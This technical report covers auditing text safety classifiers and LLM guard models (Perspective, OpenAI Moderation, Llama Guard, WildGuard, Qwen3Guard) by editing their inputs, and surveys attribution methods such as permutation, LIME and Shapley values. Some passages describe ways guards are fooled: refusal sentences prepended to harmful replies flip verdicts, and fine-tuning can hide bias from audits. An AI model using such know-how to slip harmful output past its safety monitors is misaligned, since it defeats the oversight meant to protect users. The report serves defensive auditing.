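# Measuring what text safety classifiers rely on by making realistic changes to their inputs

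## Text safety classifiers, their inputs and what reliance means

A text safety classifier is a model that scores or labels text as harmful or not. News sites use these models to check reader comments, social platforms use them to find posts to remove, and chatbot companies use them to check both what users ask and what the main language model answers. The output is usually a number or a single word, with no explanation of what in the text produced it. To find out, auditors change part of the text, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. The difference measures the classifier's *reliance* on whatever they changed.

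This report calls a change to a classifier's input an *edit*. A careless edit can easily produce text that no person or model would write, and a classifier's output on such text is poor evidence of how it treats real posts.

### What the classifiers take in and return

Toxicity scorers are the simplest type. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive someone out of the conversation. Separate scores cover attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The input includes no earlier posts and no information about who is addressing whom. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026)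 reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that its published documentation left out. An auditor who inserted a slur at character 600 would therefore have measured no reliance on it. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, but its last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Commercial moderation services cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes one that takes text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns customers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. A measurement of what such a service relies on therefore applies to the service as it was when tested.

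Guard models are language models trained to label the prompts sent to another language model, or its replies, as safe or harmful. Their input includes more than the text they label. For Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template containing a list of hazard categories, the conversation so far, and an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or from the model. When the last message is a reply, the template must still include the user's message as context. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* also describes how to get a score, by taking the probability of the first output token as the probability that the text is unsafe.

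Other guards vary this design. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a model that judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Operators can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that labels a reply token by token as the main model produces it. Some guards take a safety policy that the operator writes, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Earlier turns of the conversation can affect the verdicts of all these guards, as can the operator's policy if there is one.

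### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier's score leads to a decision once someone sets a threshold. For example, the comment software documented in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects a comment when its Perspective toxicity score exceeds 0.8, unless the site chooses another value. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, which no real comment section resembles, so a score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that a comment on a real site is toxic.

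Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful, and tries two thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Harmful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 30% | 2% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the first but raises the second, and at a threshold of 0.5, half of the texts the site removes are harmless. Accuracy is misleading here because a classifier that flagged nothing would also reach 90%. Researchers mostly report F1 instead, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are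 flagged. F1 is 0.74 in the upper row, 0.64 in the lower row and zero for the classifier that flags nothing.

Real traffic is usually far more lopsided than this. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model. It reports that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts contained self-harm content. In a million such prompts, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms against 400 true cases.

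A classifier's error rate also depends on the texts it is tested on. On its own test sets, Meta measured a false positive rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on English replies and 17.4% on conversations with search tool calls. Likewise, an error rate computed on edited texts applies to real traffic only to the extent that the edited texts resemble it.

### Input features, and why accuracy hides them

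An *input feature* is any part or property of the text whose influence someone wants to measure. It can be as small as a character. Markov and colleagues report that when OpenAI's staff probed an early moderation model by hand, they found high hate scores for texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. A feature can also be a word, a phrase, a sentence of apology at the start of a chatbot's reply, or a whole turn of a conversation. Tone and dialect are features too, but they are much harder to edit because an auditor cannot point to where they are in the text.

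A good test result does not show which features a model used to achieve it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) explains that many different models may fit the same data almost equally well, and that one may rely on entirely different information from another. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on a standard test set, then inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful replies, leaving the harmful content in place. On the unedited replies, WildGuard and a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard had similar F1 scores, 75.85 and 73.35. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from a correct "harmful" to "unharmful" on 37.72% of the harmful replies, compared with 4.93% for the Nemotron guard.

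A guard can even ignore the text it is meant to check. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a guard for chatbot replies that averaged an F1 of 72.8 over six benchmarks. They then gave it pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Its verdict mostly followed the prompt. Ordinary test sets had not exposed this, because almost every harmful reply in typical collections is harmful from its first token, and a guard can score well without using the reply.

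### Reliance on one text and over many

For a single text, a classifier's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when someone changes that feature and holds the rest of the text fixed. If replacing one word in a comment lowers its score from 0.91 to 0.62, the classifier's reliance on that word is 0.29 for that comment and that replacement. This drop changes the verdict if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.5. The measured reliance can differ depending on whether the auditor replaces the word with an empty space, a random word or a plausible word.

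Over many texts, an auditor averages these changes or computes the *flip rate*, the share of tested texts whose verdict changes after the edit. Both figures can hide differences between texts. A word that raises the score in half the texts and lowers it in the other half can average out to zero, and a flip rate of 5% may mean that the feature determines the verdict in one small class of posts and has no effect elsewhere. Both figures also depend on which texts were tested, as an error rate does.

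Fisher and colleagues define "model reliance" a little differently, as how much a model's errors grow when the feature is scrambled. A value of 2 means that the expected loss doubles. Their definition measures what the feature contributes to accuracy, so it requires correct labels. The change in output can be computed without labels, which suits an auditor facing a black box, but it does not show whether the change was an improvement.

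### What goes with the label, what the classifier uses, what it should use

Three claims are easy to conflate but need separate evidence: that a word is common in hateful posts, that a classifier uses the word, and that the classifier is biased.

Refusal sentences show how the first two differ. In WildGuardMix, the data behind WildGuard, Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals among the replies to harmful prompts, and annotators had marked none of them harmful. In GR-Train, the data behind another guard called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. Refusals are almost always labeled "unharmful" in both collections, yet the larger GuardReasoner model flipped on 15.96% of harmful replies in the test described above, less than half of WildGuard's rate. Counting labels in the training data gives a reason to suspect a shortcut (a feature that goes with the label without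 making a text harmful or harmless), but only editing the input shows how far the classifier uses it.

Which features of a text a classifier *should* use depends on the policy it enforces, and experiments can't determine this. OpenAI's hate category covers only attacks based on characteristics such as race, gender or religion, so hateful content about chess players is classified as harassment instead. Under that policy, the target's identity should affect the classification. Under Perspective's definition, a rude comment that is likely to drive someone out of the conversation is toxic whoever the target is.

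*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". This is hate speech, but "I hate oranges" is not, so a hate speech classifier should rely heavily on the word "women" to tell them apart. But "I live with two women" is harmless, and a classifier that flags it because of the identity term is making a serious mistake. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's model made a similar mistake when it classified the words "black women." alone as hateful with high confidence.

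High reliance on an identity term in a hateful sentence is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. The auditor also has to run the opposite test, keeping the term and changing the text around it. Balkır and colleagues score the two tests separately, as necessity and sufficiency.

### Unfamiliar text and unrealistic text

An edit can be *off-distribution*, meaning that it produces text unlike the classifier's training data, or *unrealistic*, meaning that it produces text that would not plausibly occur where the classifier is used. The two often occur together. Deleting "hate" from "I hate women", for example, leaves "I women", which is unlike anything in the training data or anything people post. Many researchers have instead replaced the word with a mask token, a special symbol that some language models learn to fill in during their early training. Balkır and colleagues point out that later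 training on a specific task, such as detecting hate speech, makes the masked sentence off-distribution again. If the classifier's verdict changes, the cause may be the odd input rather than the missing word.

Adding a refusal to the start of a harmful reply is off-distribution for WildGuard, because WildGuardMix contains no such reply to a harmful prompt. The edit is still realistic, since chatbots do produce replies that decline and then partly comply. Lenin and colleagues found 33,431 replies that mixed refusal with compliance among the 478,532 in their first training set. A guard's failure on such text therefore counts, even though the lack of similar training data explains it. Much ordinary traffic is also off-distribution. For example, the prompts that reached OpenAI's service were usually much longer than the texts in the public datasets available for training.

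Training data can also include sentences that hardly anyone will ever post, such as one calling a blanket selfish. OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with the names of groups and objects, including "black blanket", to teach its model that an identity term alone is not hateful. Similarity to the training data is therefore a poor test of whether an edit is realistic. To judge that, an auditor needs to know what people and models write where the classifier is used, including the misspellings people use to get past it.

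### Who needs these measurements

Developers need measurements of reliance to find faults that their test sets miss and to check whether a repair has worked. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that Alibaba's team paired unsafe training prompts with safe ones of similar form ("How to make a bomb", "How to make a cake") so that Qwen3Guard would not treat a verb like "make" as a sign of danger. Swapping the words and checking whether the verdict changes would show whether the pairs had this effect, which a higher benchmark score would not establish.

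Outside auditors usually have no access to the model or its training data, so editing inputs is one of the few tools they have. This requires a live service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets, but once the service closes nobody can submit altered versions for scoring. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services with more than five million queries. They call false positives over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and false negatives under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse. Both do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same groups.

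An average over five million queries is of limited use to someone whose post was removed. That person wants to know whether the post would have stayed up if it had named a different group, or if it had left out a slur that it quoted in order to criticize. Both questions are about what the classifier relied on in a single text. An answer could support an appeal only if it came from a version of the post that the person might actually have written.

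## The theory of measuring reliance by changing inputs

When an auditor removes a word from a comment, they must choose what to put in its place, even if it is only a gap. This choice can change a reliance score from large to zero for the same classifier. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have argued about it for years, though mostly for tables of numbers rather than text. They mainly disagree about whether a score should count the classifier's behavior on inputs that never occur.

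### One formula and four replacement rules

Let f(x) be the classifier's output on a text x, let xᵢ be the feature under study, and let q be a probability distribution over possible replacements. The classifier's reliance on feature i for this text is

Rᵢ(x) = E | f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ) |

where x′ᵢ is a random draw from q and E is the average over draws. If f returns a verdict of 0 or 1 instead of a score, the average of Rᵢ(x) over many texts is the flip rate. The absolute value keeps increases and decreases from canceling out, and an auditor who cares about direction can leave it off.

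A replacement rule is a choice of q. The table below applies four common rules to "women" in the invented comment "Those women are idiots".

| Replacement rule | What q is | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Always nothing | "Those are idiots" |
| Fixed mask | Always the same symbol | "Those", a mask symbol, "are idiots" |
| Independent draw | Words at their overall frequency, whatever surrounds the gap | "Those of are idiots" |
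| Draw given the rest | Words at their frequency in this context | "Those men are idiots" |

Under deletion and a fixed mask, q puts all its probability on one outcome, so one extra run of the classifier is enough. The two kinds of random draw need several runs. Statisticians call the independent draw *marginal* and the draw that takes the surrounding words into account *conditional*. Nobody knows the true frequencies for a whole sentence, so the conditional draw uses estimates, usually from a language model.

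If a classifier's output does not depend on a feature, replacing that feature cannot change the output, so the reliance score is zero for any q. A positive score therefore proves that the classifier uses the feature. Deletion is a partial exception, because it also moves every later word one place forward, which can itself change the output. A score of zero does not prove that the classifier ignores the feature, since q may never produce a replacement that would change the output.

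### Permutation and model reliance

The independent draw became popular through random forests, models that average many decision trees. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its column in the data table and seeing how much the model's error grows. Shuffling gives each row a value from some other row, which amounts to a draw from the feature's overall distribution.

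Fisher and colleagues refine this approach with a measure called model reliance. To estimate the error after scrambling, they combine each row's label and remaining features with the feature's value from every other row, and average the loss over all n(n − 1) combinations. For 1,000 texts that means 999,000 runs of the classifier, so they also offer a version that needs fewer runs, which splits the sample in half and swaps values between the halves. They normally divide the error after scrambling by the error on the original data, but they also allow subtraction. If the classifier makes no errors on the original data, only subtraction works, because the ratio would divide by zero.

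Fisher and colleagues distinguish changing a model's inputs from another common procedure, in which the analyst removes a feature, trains a new model without it and compares the two models' errors. That comparison measures how well the training procedure can do without the feature, rather than how much the original model relies on it. An outside auditor also can't retrain a moderation service.

Measures based on error and measures based on output sometimes coincide. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfect predictor under squared error, the growth in error equals the average squared change in output. For an imperfect classifier the two can differ greatly, because changing a word may shift many scores without making them better or worse on average.

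Permutation suits tabular data better than text, because a column such as age means the same thing in every row, while a position such as the seventh word has no consistent meaning across comments. To use permutation on text, an auditor has to define a feature that every text has a value for, such as whether it contains an identity term.

### LIME and Shapley values

Changing one word at a time can miss a word's influence when another word has the same effect. If a comment contains two slurs and either is enough to get it flagged, removing only one leaves it flagged, so neither appears to have any influence. LIME and Shapley values avoid this by changing many combinations of words.

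Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It makes many copies of a text, deletes a random subset of the words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient measures its influence on the score. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, note that word-level scores of this sort proved sensitive to how the method perturbs the text and could be unstable under paraphrase.

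Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the n words of a text and the earnings are the classifier's output. Let v(S) be the output when the classifier has only the words in the set S. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and |S| is the number of words in S. This is equivalent to adding the words in random order, crediting each one with the change in output when it arrives, and averaging over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the output on the full text and v(∅), the average output when no words are known.

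The factorials give every size of S the same total weight, 1/n. In a 30-word comment, half of the weight in a word's score therefore goes to versions that keep fewer than half of the other words. A classifier cannot run on a text with gaps, so something has to fill them, and the formula doesn't specify what. The value v(S) therefore depends on the choice of q, although the notation doesn't show it.

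Lundberg and Lee introduced the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) method and software in 2017. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with a conditional average, in which the missing features follow their distribution given the known ones. Because this average is hard to compute, they approximated it by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones.

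An exact calculation also has to cover 2ⁿ sets, more than a billion for a 30-word comment. KernelSHAP instead samples sets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. The coefficients of a regression over all the sets are exactly the Shapley values if each set with k of the n words has a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten words, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. A version with nine of its ten words replaced therefore counts as much as a version with one word replaced.

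### Three classifiers that agree on all real text

A small example shows how much depends on q. Suppose each comment has two binary features, where A is whether it contains an identity term and B is whether it contains an insult. Half the available comments have both and half have neither. One classifier flags every comment with an identity term (f = A), another flags every comment with an insult (f = B), and a third flags only comments with both (f = A·B). All three give the same verdict on each available comment, so no test set drawn from these comments can distinguish them.

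An auditor measures reliance on the identity term by drawing a new value of A independently of B, with 0 and 1 equally likely. For f = A, the verdict changes whenever the new value differs from the old one, which happens half the time, so the reliance is 0.5. For f = B, the verdict never changes, so the reliance is 0. For f = A·B, the identity term matters only in the half of the comments that contain an insult, and the draw changes it in half of those, so the reliance is 0.25. If the auditor instead draws A given B, the new value always equals the old one, and the reliance is 0 for all three classifiers.

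Deleting the identity term wherever it occurs gives different values, averaging 0.5, 0 and 0.5 over all comments. Deletion cannot distinguish f = A from f = A·B, because it never adds an identity term to a comment without an insult.

Now suppose that 45% of comments contain both an identity term and an insult, 45% contain neither, 5% contain only an identity term, and 5% contain only an insult. Among comments with an insult, 90% have an identity term. Drawing A given B then changes the value of A with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

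| Classifier | Independent draw, either case | Draw given B, always together | Draw given B, 5% in each mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| f = B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f = A·B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |

The independent draw gives the same results as before, because half of all comments still contain an identity term and half still contain an insult. But the error rates of two of the three classifiers change. If the insult is what makes a comment harmful, all three were perfect when the features always occurred together. With the mixed comments, f = A flags 10% of harmless comments and misses 10% of harmful ones, f = A·B misses 10% of harmful ones, and f = B is still perfect. The independent draw already gave different results for the three classifiers before there were any mixed comments.

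Drawing one feature given the rest can hide a feature that the classifier uses, and conditional Shapley values can also give credit to one that it ignores. Suppose the two features always occur together and a comment has both. The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known and rises to 1 once either is known, because each implies the other. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25 for all three classifiers, including f = B, which never uses the identity term. With independent draws, the identity term gets 0.5, 0 and 0.25, with the 0 for f = B.

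### The case for scores that are true to the model

Janzing and colleagues use nearly the same example, a function that returns its first input and ignores a second that always has the same value as the first. They argue that a method that gives the ignored input any credit is measuring the wrong thing.

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of an input, one has to set it to a value. In Judea Pearl's causal theory this is an intervention, which differs from observing that value. Comments that contain an identity term are more likely to contain an insult, but adding an identity term to a comment does not add an insult. The other inputs should therefore keep their ordinary distribution regardless of the value that was set, which leads to the independent draw. Janzing and colleagues conclude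 that the approximation in SHAP was right and its official definition wrong, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

A mathematical result supports this position. Borgonovo and colleagues, who want to restrict permutations, cite a proof by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the independent-draw score (the average squared change in output) is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. A conditional score can be zero even when the model does depend on the feature, as the zeros in the table show.

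Feature combinations missing from the data also matter in practice for safety classifiers, because people trying to get past a filter look for them and because ordinary traffic changes. For example, a news event can fill a comment section with harmless mentions of a group that previously came up mainly in abuse. Auditors here want to know what the classifier would do if someone changed one feature and nothing else. Developers looking for faults want to know the same thing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, recommends the interventional version for debugging.

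The two-feature example makes this side look stronger than it is, though, because all four combinations of A and B are comments that someone could write. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, independent draws almost always produce gibberish.

### The case for scores that are true to the data

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that has both gender and pregnancy as inputs. Permuting pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so it extrapolates.

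They tested the effect with simulated data in which ten features determine an outcome through a known linear formula. The first five features had equal coefficients, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. When the model was a random forest or a neural network, permutation ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. It ranked the features correctly when the model was linear. For correlated features to make permutation misleading, the model must therefore also be flexible enough to behave unpredictably away from its training data, as modern text classifiers are.

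A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on the first of two correlated features, and a random forest learned this where it had data. Elsewhere its predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature, and many of the permuted inputs fell in those regions. As a supporter of the model side can point out, the forest really does use the irrelevant feature there, so the score is accurate about the forest and wrong only about the formula behind the data. But that may not help an auditor much. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed far more outside the data than inside it, so a score that depends on behavior there partly measures chance differences in training.

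The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, a standard collection of 506 records. Unrestricted permutation gave one feature an importance of about 220, which fell to 0.72 when they restricted the permutations to plausible values. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the tax feature, and the calculation included a prediction of −1000. However, they found little overall effect for the random forest and the neural network they trained on the same data. The size of the distortion depends on the model, so an auditor who can't see inside a moderation service can't know it in advance.

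Their simulations also show why experiments have not settled the dispute. They reuse Hooker and Mentch's formula and report the "ground truth" importance of the first feature as 0.167 without correlation and 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9. The formula is the same in both cases, but the importance falls because they define it conditionally, counting only what the other features cannot supply. Janzing and colleagues would not accept this as the truth about the model, so a method that matches it is better only under the data side's definition of importance.

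Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional Shapley values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. (The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) In one test, they trained a model to detect outliers among records with 20 features. Normally all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, but in outliers the first five showed the opposite value. The detector was 100% accurate, and a correct explanation would give those five features the highest scores. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations did not do this at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds did not at the highest. Mixing features from different records had created new outliers, and the detector was reacting to the edits. Conditional draws made far fewer errors. This is strong evidence against independent draws, because the right answer was known and did not depend on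 a conditional definition of importance.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The new model had the same accuracy and made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its independent-draw Shapley value for sex dropped to zero. The conditional values for the two models were similar. They see this further training as a way to hide bias from an audit.

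Whether the zero is wrong depends on the question. Changing only the sex entry no longer affected the model's output, so zero correctly answers the question Janzing and colleagues ask. But the model could still treat men and women differently through features that correlate with sex. Similarly, a moderation model might ignore the word "women" but react to other words that appear mainly in posts about women. Swapping the identity term would then show no reliance, even though the model would still remove those posts. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such effects the indirect influence debate, and notes that some researchers want a feature to get credit for them.

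Conditional Shapley values also have a drawback, which Frye and colleagues present as an advantage. As a model approaches a perfect fit to the data, v(S) approaches the probability of the label given the features in S. The explanation then describes the data rather than the classifier. They confirmed this with survey data on drug use, where the conditional values for one fixed random forest matched values obtained by training 1,024 separate forests, one for every subset of the ten features. For a hate speech classifier, such a score could show that identity terms are common in hateful posts, which an auditor could have found by counting words.

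Conditional scores are also hard to obtain. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* calls the choice between independent and conditional draws a catch-22, because independent draws produce unfamiliar inputs and conditional draws require an extra model of how the features depend on each other. The later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, written with Zhou, likewise says in its title that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Errors in that extra model become errors in the reliance scores.

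### Letting the audit question decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) named the two sides and argued that neither choice is right in general, because it depends on what the scores are for. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the debate as ongoing. Choosing by purpose works fairly well for audits of safety classifiers. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned to react to identity terms needs a score that is true to the model. A site that wants to know which words affect decisions on its current traffic, beyond what the rest of each comment already determines, should draw replacements conditional on the rest of the comment. Someone who suspects that posts about one group are removed more often, through any direct or indirect influence, needs a measure that includes indirect influence, and can start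 by comparing removal rates.

Someone who wants to know whether a removed post would have stayed up if it had named another group needs something in between. The question is about the model, so it doesn't matter how often such posts occur. But the changed post has to be plausible, and most independent draws don't produce plausible posts.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for the fact that, in the real world, changing one feature may change others. For example, someone writing about a different group might also have used different pronouns, names and insults. If the analyst knows what causes what, the method can separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. Swapping only the group's name measures the direct effect, while measuring the total effect would require rewriting the whole post. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses "interventional" for draws that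 follow these real-world causes, but Janzing and colleagues use it for independent draws, so two scores with the same label may have been calculated differently.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. They keep the random edits of LIME and similar methods, but multiply the classifier's output for each edited input by an estimate of how likely that input is to belong to the original data. They tested this on images. It could mislead if applied to toxicity scores, because an odd sentence with a score of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.1 would end up at 0.09, as low as a harmless sentence's score. Giving strange edits less weight in the average, instead of lowering their scores, would avoid this.

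Shilpika and colleagues get their replacements from the language model they are explaining. They score a word in a prompt by comparing the probability of the model's reply given the full prompt with its probability when that word is unknown. To compute the second probability, they average over every entry in the model's vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the text on both sides. They applied this to eight models and seven prompts, with ordinary replies rather than safety verdicts. The calculation could in principle also work for a guard model, whose reply is "safe" or "unsafe", if its token probabilities are available. The replacements would then depend on the guard's estimates of which text is likely, and its training as a labeler may have distorted those estimates.

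Every conditional score depends on the texts from which replacements are drawn, and for a safety classifier the training data are often the wrong source. In the two-feature example, suppose the features always occur together in the training data, but the site where the classifier runs also gets the mixed comments. The reliance of f = A on the identity term is then 0 with replacements from the training data and 0.18 with replacements from the site's comments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses an earlier recommendation that papers reporting Shapley values should state which version they use. An audit of a text classifier should also state which texts its replacements came from.

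## Experiments that delete or mask words

An auditor can measure how much a classifier relies on a word by deleting the word, or covering it with a mask token, and seeing how far the score moves. In the *leave-one-out* procedure, the auditor does this for each word in turn, restoring it before moving to the next, so a 30-word comment takes 31 runs, including one on the full text.

The remaining text can be an odd fragment, like the earlier "I women", and part of the change in score may come from the fragment's oddness. Several experiments have tried to measure how much.

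### Scores for a set of words

Many explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, rank the words of a text by influence. To check a ranking, researchers remove the top words together and see how far the output moves. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for this in 2020. Let f be the probability that the classifier assigns to the verdict it gave on the full text. Then

Comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the chosen words)

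Sufficiency = f(full text) − f(chosen words alone)

If the ranking is right, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. For example, a classifier might be 90% sure that a comment is toxic, 30% sure once the auditor removes two words, and 85% sure when only those two words remain. The pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.05. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each score over sets containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. In a 20-word comment, the 5% set for sufficiency leaves the classifier with a single word.

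These scores differ from the necessity and sufficiency that Balkır and colleagues calculate for a word. Theirs describe the word itself and measure how often the verdict changes or stays the same over many replacements. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate a list of words that some method has picked, and they measure a change in probability, usually with one fixed replacement. The two sufficiency scores also run in opposite directions, because a word that is enough by itself to keep the verdict the same has a high sufficiency in Balkır and colleagues' sense and a low one here.

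A low sufficiency score also doesn't mean that the classifier used only the chosen words. De Cao and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 gets the same verdict as the full sequence, so that 8 scores perfectly even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the question being asked, not to the method of searching for an answer. Researchers who want to know which words a model processes have to define and measure that separately.

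### Five replacement rules compared

Both scores depend on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules on classifiers built from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a variant trained on more text. The classifiers judged either whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) or whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds, which set the starting values of some weights and the order of the training data. They then used each rule to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each test text, and measured accuracy.

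Removing words destroys information, so accuracy should fall under any of the five rules. All five remove the same share of tokens, so Hase and colleagues attribute any difference in accuracy between them to how strange the edited text is to the model.

| Replacement rule | What the classifier receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | All the tokens, with the removed ones blocked from influencing the rest | One of the two best |
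| Mask token | A mask symbol in place of each removed token | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each removed token | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Plausible words | Words that a language model proposes for the gaps | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

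Accuracy with plausible words may be low for reasons other than strangeness, since a new word can change the correct answer. For the other four rules, accuracy is a reasonable proxy for strangeness. A 10-point gap between two ways of hiding words is large, and an auditor who used only one rule would not detect it.

For models trained in the ordinary way, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding words with the attention mask or replacing them with the mask token. Both methods usually require direct access to the model. An outside auditor of a hosted moderation service can only send text, so the auditor has to delete words or replace them with plausible ones.

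### What a score on unfamiliar text reflects

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues objected to all such tests. A model may do worse on a text with missing words because information has been lost or because the input is unlike its training data, and the test doesn't show which. They preferred to remove the features from the training data as well and train a new model.

Hase and colleagues answer that this distinction does not exist for a single trained model. Only the input changed between the two runs, so replacing the words caused the drop. Making the masked text familiar would have required different training data, which would have produced a different model. Their position is close to Janzing and colleagues' view that a reliance score should describe the program as it is.

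Hase and colleagues still object to the scores, for a different reason. People who are told that a word was important to a decision expect this to reflect what the model learned about that word in training. But on unfamiliar input, the output depends heavily on the random seed and the *model prior* (what the model's design and settings lead it to output where it has no data), neither of which is determined by the training data. They call an explanation *socially misaligned* when it conveys something other than what people expect.

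Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If an auditor masks the word, the input is always a single mask token, which never occurred in the training data. Every reliance score is therefore the output for the word minus an output the model never learned. To use invented toxicity scores, two copies of a classifier might both give "idiot" 0.95 but give a lone mask token 0.10 and 0.70. Reliance on "idiot" would then be 0.85 in the first copy and 0.25 in the second, although both had learned the same thing about the word.

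The effect should be weaker in a longer comment, because the surrounding words also shape the output. Hase and colleagues used their ten seeds to put error bars on average scores, and they leave how much the seed changes individual explanations to later work. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) cites more direct evidence from Zafar and colleagues, who found in 2021 that two nearly equivalent models with different starting weights can produce different explanations.

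### Training on texts with missing words

Hase and colleagues make edited texts familiar to the model by adding, for every text in a training batch, a copy with the same label and a random 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between replacement rules, although attention masking still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were missing. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

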